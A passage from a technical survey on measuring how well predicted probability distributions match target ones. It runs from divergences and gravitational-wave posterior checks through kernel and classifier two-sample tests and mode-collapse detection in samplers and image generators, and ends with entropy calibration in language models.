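Since m is at least half of p and half of q everywhere, neither ratio can exceed 2. The JS divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit. For the running example, the values in nats, alongside the total variation distance, are:

| Prediction | Forward KL(p‖q) | Reverse KL(q‖p) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
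| A (exact) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (peaks too narrow) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| C (left mode missing) | 8.31 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| D (one broad Gaussian) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| E (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

C's forward divergence means that, averaged on a logarithmic scale, C gives real outcomes about 4,000 times less density than the target does. The factor for D is only 1.6. Of the four wrong predictions, D has the lowest forward divergence and the highest reverse divergence.

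The sizes of the two divergences distinguish a narrow prediction from one that lost a mode. Knowing which is larger isn't enough, because the forward divergence is larger than the reverse in both B and C. Losing one of two equal modes adds at most log 2 to the reverse divergence, however far away the lost mode was. Peaks narrow enough to match C's forward divergence would have about 0.22 of the right width and a reverse divergence of about 1.0. Peaks that match C's reverse divergence would have a forward divergence of only 3.3.

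This works because the modes are far apart. If they were at −2 and 2, losing one would give a forward divergence of 3.4 and a reverse divergence of 0.63, while peaks a third of the right width would give 2.5 and 0.63. The two faults would then be much harder to tell apart. E is also a difficult case because its values, 0.51 and 0.37, are not far from the 0.51 and 0.24 that somewhat narrow peaks would give.

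The JS divergence is symmetric, so it can't show whether a prediction is too narrow or too wide. If the target had B's narrow peaks and the network predicted A's wide ones, the value would still be 0.09. It is also nearly the same for B and E, and it stops growing once two distributions no longer overlap. If the modes were twice as far apart, C's forward divergence would rise to 35, but its JS divergence would stay at 0.22. This stability makes it convenient to compare results across problems, which is one reason astronomers like the measure.

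### Comparing posteriors with a trusted sampler

Gravitational-wave astronomers often have a slow but trusted sampler that draws samples from a reference posterior, usually without providing a normalised density. They therefore smooth the reference and predicted samples into density curves, one parameter at a time, and compute the JS divergence between the two curves.

*Bayesian inference for compact binary coalescences with BILBY* (Romero-Shaw, Talbot and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to check the new analysis package Bilby against an older one on the eleven signals in the first LIGO–Virgo catalogue. Two finite sets of samples never match exactly, so the paper first measures the divergence that arises by chance. Between sets of samples from the same Gaussian, it was up to about 0.0010 nats with 2,000 samples and 0.0004 with 5,000, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples.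 Two runs of the older program on the same signal, with identical settings, typically differed by 0.0007 nats and at most by 0.0015.

Romero-Shaw and colleagues inspected by eye every signal in which a parameter's divergence exceeded 0.0015 nats, and concluded that values up to about 0.002 were harmless. Two of the eleven signals exceeded 0.002. In one, the largest divergence was 0.0064 nats, in a sky coordinate, but the cumulative curves agreed within the expected error. This divergence came largely from the estimator, whose smoothing couldn't reproduce the posterior's sharp edge. The results for the other signal also disagreed on sky position, and the researchers had not found the cause.

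Later work adopted similar values. *Importance nested sampling with normalising flows* (Williams, Veitch and Messenger, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.002 nats for 5,000 samples. In its comparison of three samplers on a simulated neutron-star merger, the divergence exceeded the threshold for only one spin parameter. For that parameter, one sampler differed from the other two by 0.0022 and 0.0026 nats, while those two differed from each other by 0.0005 nats.

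Prathaban, Hoy and Williams (2026), in *Leveraging rapid parameter estimates for efficient gravitational-wave Bayesian inference via posterior repartitioning*, also compare sets of 5,000 samples, but their threshold is 0.05 bits, or 0.035 nats, which is 17 times the 0.002-nat threshold. They credit it to the catalogue paper and describe lower values as statistically consistent. That description is generous, because at this sample size chance alone produces differences nearly a hundred times smaller than 0.035 nats. The 0.002 threshold is close to the sampling noise, while 0.035 is better understood as a tolerance for differences that may be real. For comparison, Romero-Shaw and colleagues note that switching between two models of the gravitational waveform typically changes the posteriors by about 0.02 nats.

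*Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (Spadaro, Gair and colleagues, 2026) translates such numbers into differences between two Gaussians, which are easier to interpret. A divergence of 0.02 bits corresponds to shifting the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, or to making one Gaussian 1.3 times as wide as the other. The same calculation gives the equivalents of the two thresholds, and the last column adds the share of mass that a prediction could drop by missing a separate mode.

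| JS divergence | Shift of the mean (standard deviations) | Ratio of widths | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 nats | 0.13 | 1.09 | 0.6% |
| 0.014 nats (0.02 bits) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4% |
| 0.035 nats (0.05 bits) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 0.069 nats (0.1 bits) | 0.8 | 1.75 | 19% |

A posterior could thus lose a mode with almost a tenth of the probability and still pass a threshold of 0.035 nats. Prathaban and colleagues, who speed up a standard sampler by starting it from a quick approximation, saw a similar loss on a smaller scale in their tests. For one simulated signal, the standard run put 0.6% of its samples in a second peak in the inclination angle, which the accelerated run missed. Every parameter of that signal still passed. If the peak is well separated, losing it produces a divergence of about 0.002 nats, which would only just have exceeded even the stricter threshold.

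Spadaro and colleagues used the measure on a normalizing flow that infers the parameters of black-hole pairs from simulated data for LISA, a planned space detector. They compared the flow's posteriors with those from a slow sampler on 100 simulated signals at each of two strengths. The median divergence of the worst parameter was 0.02 bits for the weaker signals and 0.1 bits for the stronger ones. Reweighting the flow's samples by the ratio of the target density to the predicted density lowered these medians to 0.01 and 0.0007 bits. They didn't compute divergences for a third group of much stronger signals, because the flow's posteriors there were visibly too broad.

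Each of these comparisons covers a single parameter, so it can miss errors in how parameters depend on each other. In the earlier example of two peaks placed at the wrong corners of a square, the JS divergence is zero for both parameters.

### Classifiers as two-sample tests

A classifier can compare joint distributions without any smoothing. The classifier two-sample test takes equal numbers of samples from p and q at the same input, trains a classifier on some of them to tell the two sources apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If p and q are identical, no classifier can beat 50% except by chance.

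The best possible classifier attributes a sample to p wherever p is larger than q. Its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,TV(p,q)$$

so the ideal scores are 0.66 for B, 0.75 for C, 0.70 for D and 0.70 for E. The classifier's log loss also carries information, because its lowest possible value is log 2 minus the JS divergence.

A real classifier can't beat the ideal one except by chance, so its score tends to understate the difference between the predicted and true distributions. A classifier that is too simple, or that is trained on too few samples, makes a bad posterior look good. The score also has a standard error, which is 0.016 with 1,000 held-out samples, so a score of 0.52 could easily be due to chance.

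Like the JS divergence, the score doesn't distinguish over-confident predictions from conservative ones. Hermans and colleagues show this in a figure where one posterior of each kind scores 0.7. With Gaussians, a prediction 2.4 times too narrow and one 2.4 times too wide both have an ideal score of 0.70, but the 90% region covers 51% of outcomes for the first and more than 99.9% for the second. D and E are another such pair, with coverages of 99% and 63%. For a physicist who wants to avoid excluding the true parameters, a score of 0.7 is therefore close to useless without a coverage check.

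The ordinary test needs many true samples at one input, which real data rarely provide. Linhart and colleagues proposed a local version, which Chattejee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, mention as a way to compare two conditional distributions at a given observation. It can use one real outcome at each of many inputs:

1. Pair every input with its real outcome and with one sample from q.
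2. Train a classifier on both x and y to recognise the real pairs.
3. At the input of interest, draw many samples from q and compute the classifier's probability that each is real.
4. Average the squared distance of these probabilities from ½.
5. Repeat with the two labels swapped at random within each pair, to find out how large the average gets by chance.

If q equals p at that input, an ideal classifier returns ½ for every sample. For C it would return ⅓ around the right-hand mode, because q is twice as high as p there. The test can therefore detect the missing mode even though none of the samples in step 3 come from it. But the classifier has to learn about this input from other inputs, so it can miss a local error if few training inputs are similar to this one.

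### Conditional Congruence

Kernel methods replace the classifier with a fixed measure of similarity. For two outcomes, a common choice is

$$k(y,y') = e^{-(y-y')^2/2h^2}$$

which is 1 if they coincide and close to 0 if they lie many widths h apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

$$MMD^2 = E[k(Y,Y')] + E[k(\hat Y,\hat Y')] - 2E[k(Y,\hat Y)]$$

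Y and Y′ are independent draws from p, and Ŷ and Ŷ′ are independent draws from q. This kernel is characteristic, which means that the MMD is zero only if p and q are equal.

Young, Sinema and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Calibration*, call a prediction congruent if q equals p at that input. To estimate the distance from congruence, they assume that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions. They draw one sample ŷ from q at each of n test inputs and, for an input x, give every test case a weight that depends on its similarity to x:

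$$w(x) = (K + n\lambda I)^{-1} k(x)$$

K holds the similarities between all pairs of test inputs, k(x) their similarities to x, and λ = 0.1 controls the smoothing. The Conditional Congruence Error (CCE) is the MMD computed with these weights:

$$CCE^2(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \big[k(y_i,y_j) + k(\hat y_i,\hat y_j) - 2k(y_i,\hat y_j)\big]$$

The method can estimate how reliable a network is on a new input x because it doesn't need an observed outcome for x itself. All it needs from q is samples. For images, Young and colleagues first convert each picture into a vector with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions.

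In the first test, the model ignored its input, like the climatological forecaster. It predicted N(0,10) everywhere, while the target was N(3x, 1), with x drawn from N(0,1). The CCE showed how the mismatch changed with x. In the second, four small networks predicted counts that varied widely for some inputs and very little for others. Two of them used the Poisson and negative binomial distributions, whose variance can't be smaller than their mean. The CCE was highest for these two where the counts hardly varied, and near zero for the two more flexible networks.

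Young and colleagues tested three networks that predict the number of people in a photograph. The true distribution is unknown for these images, so they deliberately degraded the test data. The average CCE rose steadily as they blurred the images, added noise to the labels, or blended pairs of images and their labels.

They also report that the CCE ranks models in broadly the same order as calibration error and log loss. This holds for some of their datasets but not for the people-counting task, where the Poisson network had the best average CCE of seven models (0.061) but the worst calibration error and the fourth-best log loss.

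The width of the outcome kernel may partly explain such disagreements. Young and colleagues set h to the standard deviation of all test outcomes. If every input had the two-peaked target, h would be about 3.2. The exact MMD for the running example shows what difference that makes:

| Prediction | MMD with h = 3.2 | MMD with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B (peaks too narrow) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| C (left mode missing) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
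| D (one broad Gaussian) | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| E (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With the wider kernel, B scores as almost perfect because outcomes one or two units apart count as nearly the same. This kernel detects lost or misweighted modes well but is poor at detecting peaks of the wrong width. The KL divergences, which don't depend on a kernel width, are large for B.

The smoothing between inputs also means that a network could be badly wrong on a rare kind of input and still get a low CCE there. Suppose the inputs fall into groups, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The weights for an input whose group makes up a share f of the data then add up to f/(f + 0.1). This sum is 0.83 for a group that makes up half of the data, but 0.09 for one that makes up 1%, which shrinks the CCE about elevenfold.

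A distance of zero guarantees that the distributions are equal if the kernels for both inputs and outcomes are characteristic. For images, however, Young and colleagues compare inputs with a cubic polynomial kernel, which isn't characteristic. Their experiments with damaged images suggest that the measure still works, at least for large errors.

### A kernel test with nearest neighbours

Even a perfect network has a positive CCE on a finite test set, so the number alone can't settle whether an error is real. Chattejee and colleagues turn the same idea into a significance test. They also draw one sample ŷ from q per input, but compare each case only with its K nearest neighbours. For two neighbouring cases i and j, they compute

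$$H_{ij} = k(y_i,y_j) + k(\hat y_i,\hat y_j) - k(y_i,\hat y_j) - k(\hat y_i,y_j)$$

and average H over all pairs of neighbours. If q equals p at every input, the real outcome and the sample are interchangeable, so each H averages exactly zero. This holds even if neighbouring inputs have very different targets. Similarity between neighbours therefore matters for finding errors, but its absence doesn't cause false alarms.

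Dividing the average by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a statistic that approaches a standard Gaussian for large samples, so we reject the network at the 5% level if the statistic falls outside ±1.96. The proof requires a characteristic kernel, certain bounds on its moments, and inputs whose pairwise distances vary continuously. It also requires K to grow more slowly than the 44th root of the number of cases, which is below 1.4 even for a million cases, so in practice K has to stay fixed. Given enough data, the test detects any difference between q and p, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the test set.

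For small test sets, Chatterjee and colleagues offer a second version of the test. It draws many sets of samples from q at the test inputs, then compares the real outcomes and all the other sets with one reference set. The test rejects q if the real outcomes differ from the reference set more than nearly all the other sets do. Its false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any number of cases.

In simulations with two classes, the large-sample test raised false alarms 3% to 7% of the time, so the approximation worked well even with only 100 cases. A competing kernel test had slightly more power in these simulations, probably because it used the predicted probabilities directly instead of samples.

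The order reversed for continuous outcomes. The target was a sine wave with noise that grew with x, and the model was a straight line with constant noise. With 50 or 75 test cases, the nearest-neighbour test rejected the model more often than the competing test did, and its rejection rate increased as K rose from 2 to 10. Even when the wave was so shallow that a straight line fitted it well, the test had some power because the width of the predicted distribution was still wrong.

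Chatterjee and colleagues also applied the test to image classifiers that tell two kinds of animal apart, using 1,000 test pictures at a time. The test rejected the bird–cat and cat–dog classifiers in all 100 repetitions. After they recalibrated the probabilities on separate data, the rejection rate dropped to 5–8% for birds and cats, about what chance would produce, and to 13–17% for cats and dogs.

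These classifier experiments use neighbours among the predictions, not the inputs, so they test distribution calibration. A network that ignores its input could pass this test. Testing whether q equals p requires neighbours among the inputs x, which Chattejee and colleagues use in their test for posterior networks.

Opposite errors can again cancel when the test uses neighbours in x, for example if a network predicts E for half of the inputs and its mirror image for the rest. H is positive on average for two cases with the same error and equally negative for two with opposite errors, so if each neighbourhood contains both errors in equal numbers, the contributions cancel and the test has almost no power. More data help only once the nearest neighbours are close enough to share the same error, which can take a very large test set if x has many dimensions.

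The test's power also depends on the kind of error. If every input had the two-peaked target and the same wrong prediction, a test using a kernel of width 1 and ten neighbours would need a few dozen cases at most to detect C reliably, but nearly a thousand to detect B. These are rough estimates from the large-sample formula.

### Why log loss can't supply the missing number

Log loss needs only one outcome per input and no kernel, but its expected value is the divergence plus the entropy of p, which is usually unknown. The entropy cancels when we compare two models, so log loss gives only the difference between their divergences. D's log loss is 2.57 and E's is 2.62, so D is closer to the target by 0.05 nats, but their divergences could be 0.46 and 0.51 or 0.01 and 0.06.

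A better model gives a lower bound on D's divergence. If a third network has an expected log loss of 2.20, D's divergence must be at least 0.37. Failing to find a better network does not show that the divergence is small, since all the candidates may share the same weakness.

Young and colleagues give this unknown minimum as a reason to prefer the CCE, whose population version is zero for a perfect network. This is an advantage, but the two measures weigh errors differently. B has a worse log loss than D but a better MMD at both kernel widths. So a low CCE is not evidence that the KL divergence is low, especially when the kernel is wide.

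## Can missing modes be detected without samples from the true distribution?

Log loss and coverage reveal prediction C's missing left mode only because half of the real outcomes fall in that mode. Some networks have no real outcomes to compare with. A neural sampler, for example, learns from a formula for the target density, and its users have only that formula and the network's own samples.

Those samples can fail to reveal a missing mode. C's samples all lie near a peak of the target, so their average log target density is −2.11, the same as for the correct prediction A. *Sampling U(1) gauge theory using a re-trainable conditional flow-based model* (2023) therefore recommends averaging log q over samples from the target. That average is the negative of the log loss, so it reveals C's missing mode, but computing it requires target samples, which are unavailable here.

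### Effective sample size

The usual health check for a sampler uses importance weights. Suppose we can compute p̃ = Zp, the target density multiplied by an unknown constant Z. Each sample y_i from the network gets the weight w_i = p̃(y_i)/q(y_i), which is large where the network samples too rarely. The effective sample size (ESS), as a fraction of the n samples drawn, is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

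The normalized ESS is 1 if all the weights are equal and 1/n if a single sample has all the weight. For C, nearly every sample lies where p/q is ½, so the weights are almost equal. With 1,000 samples, the ESS in a typical run is about 0.99 for C but only 0.54 for the broad Gaussian D.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, produced the same effect in 16 dimensions with a sampler that reproduced only one of the eight Gaussians in the target mixture. The sampler missed 87% of the mass, yet its ESS was between 0.979 and 0.996. Normalizing flows trained on the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a lost mode only mildly, also had a high ESS (0.91 to 0.97) although they reached only two of the eight components.

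Suppose q equals p/ω inside a region that holds a share ω of p's mass, and is zero elsewhere. Every weight then equals Zω, so the ESS is 1 whatever ω is. If log q is only within δ of its ideal value throughout the region, the ESS is still at least e^(−4δ), or 0.67 for δ = 0.1. This bound doesn't depend on ω either.

### Missing mass and its two parts

Xu measures what is absent with the missing mass. Let p_j be the share of the target's mass that belongs to mode j, and q_j the share of the network's samples that land there. Then

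$$M = \sum_j \max(p_j - q_j,\, 0)$$

The terms with q_j = 0 add up to the support loss, and the remaining terms add up to the weight misallocation. M is the total variation distance between the two lists of mode weights. It doesn't detect errors of width or shape, so it is zero for D, because D puts half of its mass on each side.

The weights also give an estimate of Z, because their average would be exactly Z if q reached all of p. If q leaves out some modes entirely, the average is instead

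$$E_q[w] = Z\,(1 - \text{support loss})$$

We can therefore measure support loss by comparing this average with a value of Z from another method. But if q reaches every mode, the average is Z even when the proportions are wrong. For example, E gives the left mode probability 0.1. A tenth of its samples have weight 5Z and the rest have weight 0.56Z, so the average is still Z.

| Prediction | Support loss | Misallocation | ESS, 1,000 samples | Average weight ÷ Z |
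|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C (left mode missing) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| D (one broad Gaussian) | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| E (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1 |

Effective sample size (ESS) responds to misallocation but not to support loss, and comparing normalising constants does the reverse. Xu confirmed that comparing constants does not detect misallocation, using twelve artificial samplers that reached every mode but misallocated up to 64% of the mass. The estimated missing mass was 0.0000 for all twelve. The reference constant came from sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which moves a population of samples through a series of distributions that ends at the target. More computation would not help, because the true values of the two constants are equal.

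C's density is not zero on the left, so the average weight would approach Z with an extremely large number of samples, but only about 3 in 10 million of C's samples fall below −2. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, therefore define an effective support, the set of points where q exceeds a small fraction of p. In a physical system whose density has two well-separated modes in one of its phases, they found that a flow trained on the reverse divergence gave biased estimates of the free energy, which depends on Z.

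Nicoli and colleagues also estimate Z from target samples, by averaging q/p̃ and inverting the result. For C this gives the correct Z, which is twice the estimate from C's own samples, and the disagreement shows that C has lost a mode. The target samples must cover both modes for this to work. If they come from a Markov chain stuck in the right-hand mode, both estimates are Z/2 and the comparison fails to detect the lost mode.

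### Searching for the modes

If we know where the modes are, we can count how many samples land in each. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) turns these counts into a score based on their entropy. The score is 1 if every mode gets an equal share of the samples and 0 if one mode gets them all. With two equal modes, A would score 1, E 0.47 and C 0. The method needs a list of modes, which is available for artificial benchmarks but rarely otherwise.

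Xu finds the modes by searching the target density:

1. Start many optimisation runs from widely scattered points. Each climbs to a peak of log p̃, using second derivatives for the final steps. Merge the runs that reach the same peak.
2. Estimate the mass of each mode from the height and curvature of its peak, as if it were Gaussian. Divide by the total to get p_j.
3. Draw samples from the network and assign each to the nearest mode, measuring distance relative to that mode's width. The shares are q_j, and M follows.

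With A_j for the matrix of second derivatives of −log p̃ at peak y_j, and d for the number of dimensions, the mass in step 2 is

$$\log m_j = \log \tilde p(y_j) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det A_j$$

Real peaks are not Gaussian, but an error that multiplies every m_j by the same factor cancels in the division. If the factors vary but stay within a fraction η of a common value, the error in M is at most 2η/(1−η), or about 0.11 for η = 0.05.

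The procedure uses neither Z nor the density of q, so it also works for models that only produce samples. Xu compared it with the best of several SMC settings on three 16-dimensional targets with known answers. Compute is relative to that used to train the sampler, and errors are averages over five runs.

| Target | Cost of search | Error in M | Cost of SMC | Error in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, 8 modes | 2.7% | 0.018 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
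| Same, larger search | 10.4% | 0.0001 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| Many-Well, 32 modes | 2.7% | 0.0014 | 281.7% | 0.008 |
| Many-Well, rotated and stretched | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 281.7% | 0.111 |

An error of about 0.001, from a search that takes 2.7% of the training time, is thus typical of the two Many-Well targets but not of the Gaussian mixture. The search also takes longer as the dimension grows because it uses second derivatives. At 128 dimensions it took 18.7% of the training time, and Xu expects it to take as long as training at around 700 dimensions.

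The search also worked on a sampler without a computable density, for which neither ESS nor the average weight exists. With one training setting, the sampler reached 1 of 32 modes and missed 57% of the mass. With another, it reached all 32 but misallocated 56% of the mass. The errors in M were 0.0025 and 0.0057. The second result shows that a sampler can misallocate mass without losing support, but it comes from only two runs, which is too few to tell how often this happens.

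### When the search finds nothing wrong

A search that overlooks a mode can wrongly indicate that no modes are missing. If it found only the right-hand peak of our target, it would assign all of the target's mass and all of C's samples to that peak, and M would be zero.

Xu guards against this by comparing the full search with one a quarter of the size. The full search passes if it finds less than 10% more modes and less than 10% more total mass than the smaller one, and if modes that only one run reached hold less than 5% of the mass. Of 60 combinations of target, search size and random seed, 16 passed. Fifteen of those had an error below 0.01, and one, from a small search on the Gaussian mixture, was badly wrong. Thirteen of the 16 used the largest search size, so there is little evidence about how reliable the check is for smaller searches. Even if we treat the 16 as independent trials,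 one failure is compatible with up to 30% of passing searches being wrong.

Both the search and the safeguard can fail when a mode is hard to reach. If each run has a chance α of reaching it, all R runs miss it with probability (1−α)^R. For α = 1/1,000 and R = 1,024, that probability is 36%, however much mass the mode has.

Xu also proves that no method based on finitely many evaluations of the target can certify that nothing is missing. For any such method, we can add a Gaussian bump of width 1 to p̃, very far from every point the method evaluates, because finitely many points can't fill an unlimited space. A Gaussian's tails fall so fast that, at the evaluated points, the change in p̃ and its first two derivatives is smaller than the computer's precision. The method therefore returns the same answer, even if the bump holds 99% of the total mass. Knowing the range of possible values and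 the minimum width of a peak would rule out such a bump, but a grid fine enough to use that knowledge becomes impractical beyond a few dimensions.

A cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 energy minima shows how this limits the method in practice. At low temperatures a single minimum holds nearly all the mass, so there is no other important mode to miss. At higher temperatures several minima matter, but a search with 500 runs captured only 3–4% of the mass that 6,000 runs found. Xu found no temperature at which the cluster had several important modes and the search was reliable.

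### Conditional predictors with a known density

All of this requires a target density that we can compute up to a constant. A posterior has one if we can evaluate the likelihood, since p(y|x) is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. We can do this for gravitational-wave signals because physicists have formulas for the waveform and the noise. Chattejee and colleagues note that most real simulators have an intractable likelihood, which rules out most simulation-based inference. Weather forecasts, redshifts estimated from colours and generated images also lack a target density we can compute.

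Gravitational-wave astronomers use ESS, usually called sampling efficiency. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) proposes using it to flag failures of a neural posterior. *Fortifying gravitational-wave population inference with normalizing flows* (2026) uses it as the main quality check. That study drew a million samples per event, and computing their weights took 5 to 30 minutes on 16 processor cores. The median efficiency was 10%, ranging from 0.4% to 39%. *BilbyFlow* (2026) classes anything above about 1% as good.

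An efficiency of 1% may well be good enough for generating samples quickly, but even 99% would not rule out missing modes. Reweighting can't recover a missing mode, because it only changes the weights of existing samples. These networks are trained on simulated pairs with log loss, so they are less likely to drop a mode than a sampler trained on the reverse divergence.

Xu's search would be a useful addition here, but it would take more computation than the percentages above suggest. Each observation x has its own target p(y|x), so a user would have to repeat the search for every event, whereas the network needs training only once.

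### Real samples but no density

Developers of image generators have the opposite problem, with plenty of real images but no formula for the density. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives the basic definitions. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside the support of the real distribution, and recall is the share of real samples that fall inside the support of the generated one. The α-precision and β-recall from the section on credible regions refine these measures by replacing the full support with smaller regions.

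An image generator can have high precision but low recall. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, compared with 0.83 and 0.57 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2.

The true supports are unknown, so the usual estimates build them from balls around samples. Recall is the share of real samples that lie in at least one ball around a generated sample, where each ball extends to that sample's k-th nearest generated neighbour. Precision is the share of generated samples that lie in at least one ball built the same way around the real samples. Two related measures, coverage and density, use only the balls around real samples. Coverage is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated sample. Density counts how many balls each generated sample lies in and divides by k, so a single outlier with a huge ball has little influence.

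Recall can rise when modes are removed from the generated set, because having fewer generated samples makes the balls around the remaining ones larger. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, saw this in tests on medical scans. As they dropped more modes, recall rose at all twelve layers of the network they used to compare images, while coverage, whose balls depend only on the real scans, fell steadily.

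Neither recall nor coverage measures proportions well. For E, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, the left mode has about 500 real samples and 100 generated ones. Coverage is about 0.80 with k = 5, and close to 1 with k = 70, because almost every ball then contains a generated sample. Räisä and colleagues tested both measures by removing nine of ten modes. Recall behaved correctly when they removed the modes one at a time, but not when they faded out all nine together. Coverage passed both tests, but the researchers advise against using any current measure of this kind to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms.

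*CADMA* (2026) fixes the problem of proportions by pairing samples. A real sample can pair with a generated one inside its ball, and each sample can belong to only one pair. An algorithm finds the largest number of pairs, and the score is the share of real samples with a partner. For E, the 100 generated samples on the left can pair with only 100 of the 500 real ones, so the score is about 0.6. For C it is 0.5. The score therefore estimates 1 − M when the modes are well separated.

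The main experiment used a mixture of seven Gaussians and gradually moved generated samples from six of them to the seventh, so the ideal score fell from 1 to 1/7. The pairing score was off by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.025 for a calibrated version of coverage, 0.204 for standard coverage and 0.206 for recall. The comparison slightly disadvantages recall, which by definition should stay at 1 until the six modes are empty.

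CADMA also reports two diagnostic scores. Its "mode dropping" score is coverage minus the pairing score, and its "mode collapse" score is the share of generated samples that lie in some ball but have no partner. With a large k, E gets about 0.4 on both, while C gets 0 for dropping and 0.5 for collapse. Despite its name, the dropping score measures misallocation rather than support loss. It is zero for C because a mode with no generated samples lowers coverage and the pairing score equally. For the same reason, the score in the seven-mode experiment rose at first and fell once the six modes were empty.

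### One outcome per input

These measures compare two large sets of samples, but when inputs are continuous, each conditional prediction has at most one real outcome to compare it with. Hassanaly, Glaws and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial sampling of unknown and high-dimensional conditional distributions* that coverage-type measures fail in this case. During training, too, a conditional image generator has only one true image for each input, and *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE* (2018) argues that the generator tends to collapse around that image.

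Opposite errors cancel when all the inputs are pooled, as they do in a PIT histogram. If the network predicts C for half of the inputs and the mirror image of C for the rest, its recall, coverage and pairing score are as good as a perfect model's, even though M is 0.5 at every input.

Pooling only similar inputs is better, but each pool needs enough real outcomes. A mode with 10% of the mass has a 5% chance of being absent from 29 outcomes, and a mode with 1% has the same chance of being absent from 299. If inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube and count as similar when they share a cell with sides of 0.1, getting 29 outcomes per cell takes about 290 cases with one input variable and 2.9 million with five.

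The result also depends on which samples we compare the pooled outcomes with. Comparing them with samples from q at a single input assumes that the target barely changes within the neighbourhood. If the target instead jumps between N(−3,1) and N(3,1) from one input to the next, the network will seem to have lost a mode even if it predicts every jump correctly. Drawing one sample from q at each neighbour's own input avoids this false alarm, but we then have to assume that the errors at neighbouring inputs are similar enough not to cancel when pooled.

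Some assumption of this kind is often unavoidable. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) study tests of whether y depends on x in the same way in two data sets with separate, continuous inputs. They prove that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for all continuous distributions, its chance of detecting any real difference is also at most 5%. Because inputs never repeat, a single relationship that changes abruptly from one input to the next could explain any difference between the data sets. This limit does not apply to comparing two distributions without inputs, or to the nearest-neighbour test of Chatterjee and colleagues, which draws from q at the same inputs as the real outcomes.

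Hassanaly and colleagues use regression instead of pooling. Their network reconstructs the fine detail of a wind field from a coarse version, and many detailed fields fit each coarse one. They use the whole data set to estimate the mean and variance of the detail given the coarse field, then compare these with those of the network's samples. This check would expose C and E but not D, which has the right mean and variance.

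## What do these measures show about language models?

A language model predicts a probability distribution over the next token, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. Multiplying these predictions gives a distribution over whole texts of T tokens:

$$q(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(y_t|x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Calibration therefore means different things for a short answer and for a long text. If the prompt is a multiple-choice question, the outcome is a single letter, and we can count how often the model is right when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits, which is far too many to check their probabilities by counting. We can still measure the entropy calibration error, because it needs only the log-probabilities of generated and human texts. Base models, which have only learned to predict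 text, tend to do well on the multiple-choice test but badly on entropy calibration.

### Small errors that build up

In 2019, *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* compared entropy with log loss for four models, including OpenAI's GPT-2. It reported both as perplexities, which are exponentials of the values in nats. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. The last column gives the difference between entropy and log loss in nats.

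| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | Entropy calibration error per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM, Billion Word | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, Billion Word | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

All four errors are positive, so the text these models generate has more entropy than human text, even though nobody knows the exact entropy of human text.

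GPT-2 has the lowest log loss of the four and the largest error. This is possible because log loss measures each prediction after a human-written passage, but when the model generates text, it continues from its own words, including its mistakes.

A model's log loss on human text can be much lower than the entropy of the text it generates. Suppose human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and a model predicts it perfectly, except for a 0.1% chance of emitting a junk token at each step. After junk, it picks all later tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives an entropy of 10.8 nats per token. Its log loss on human text is 3.001 nats per token, because human text never contains junk. But after 1,000 steps, 63% of the generated texts contain junk, and the entropy of the next token, averaged across texts, is 7.9 nats.

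The 2019 paper proves a bound on this drift. Let ε be the forward KL divergence per token and M the size of the vocabulary. After mixing a tiny share of the uniform distribution into the model, so that no text has probability near zero, the entropy and the log loss per token differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

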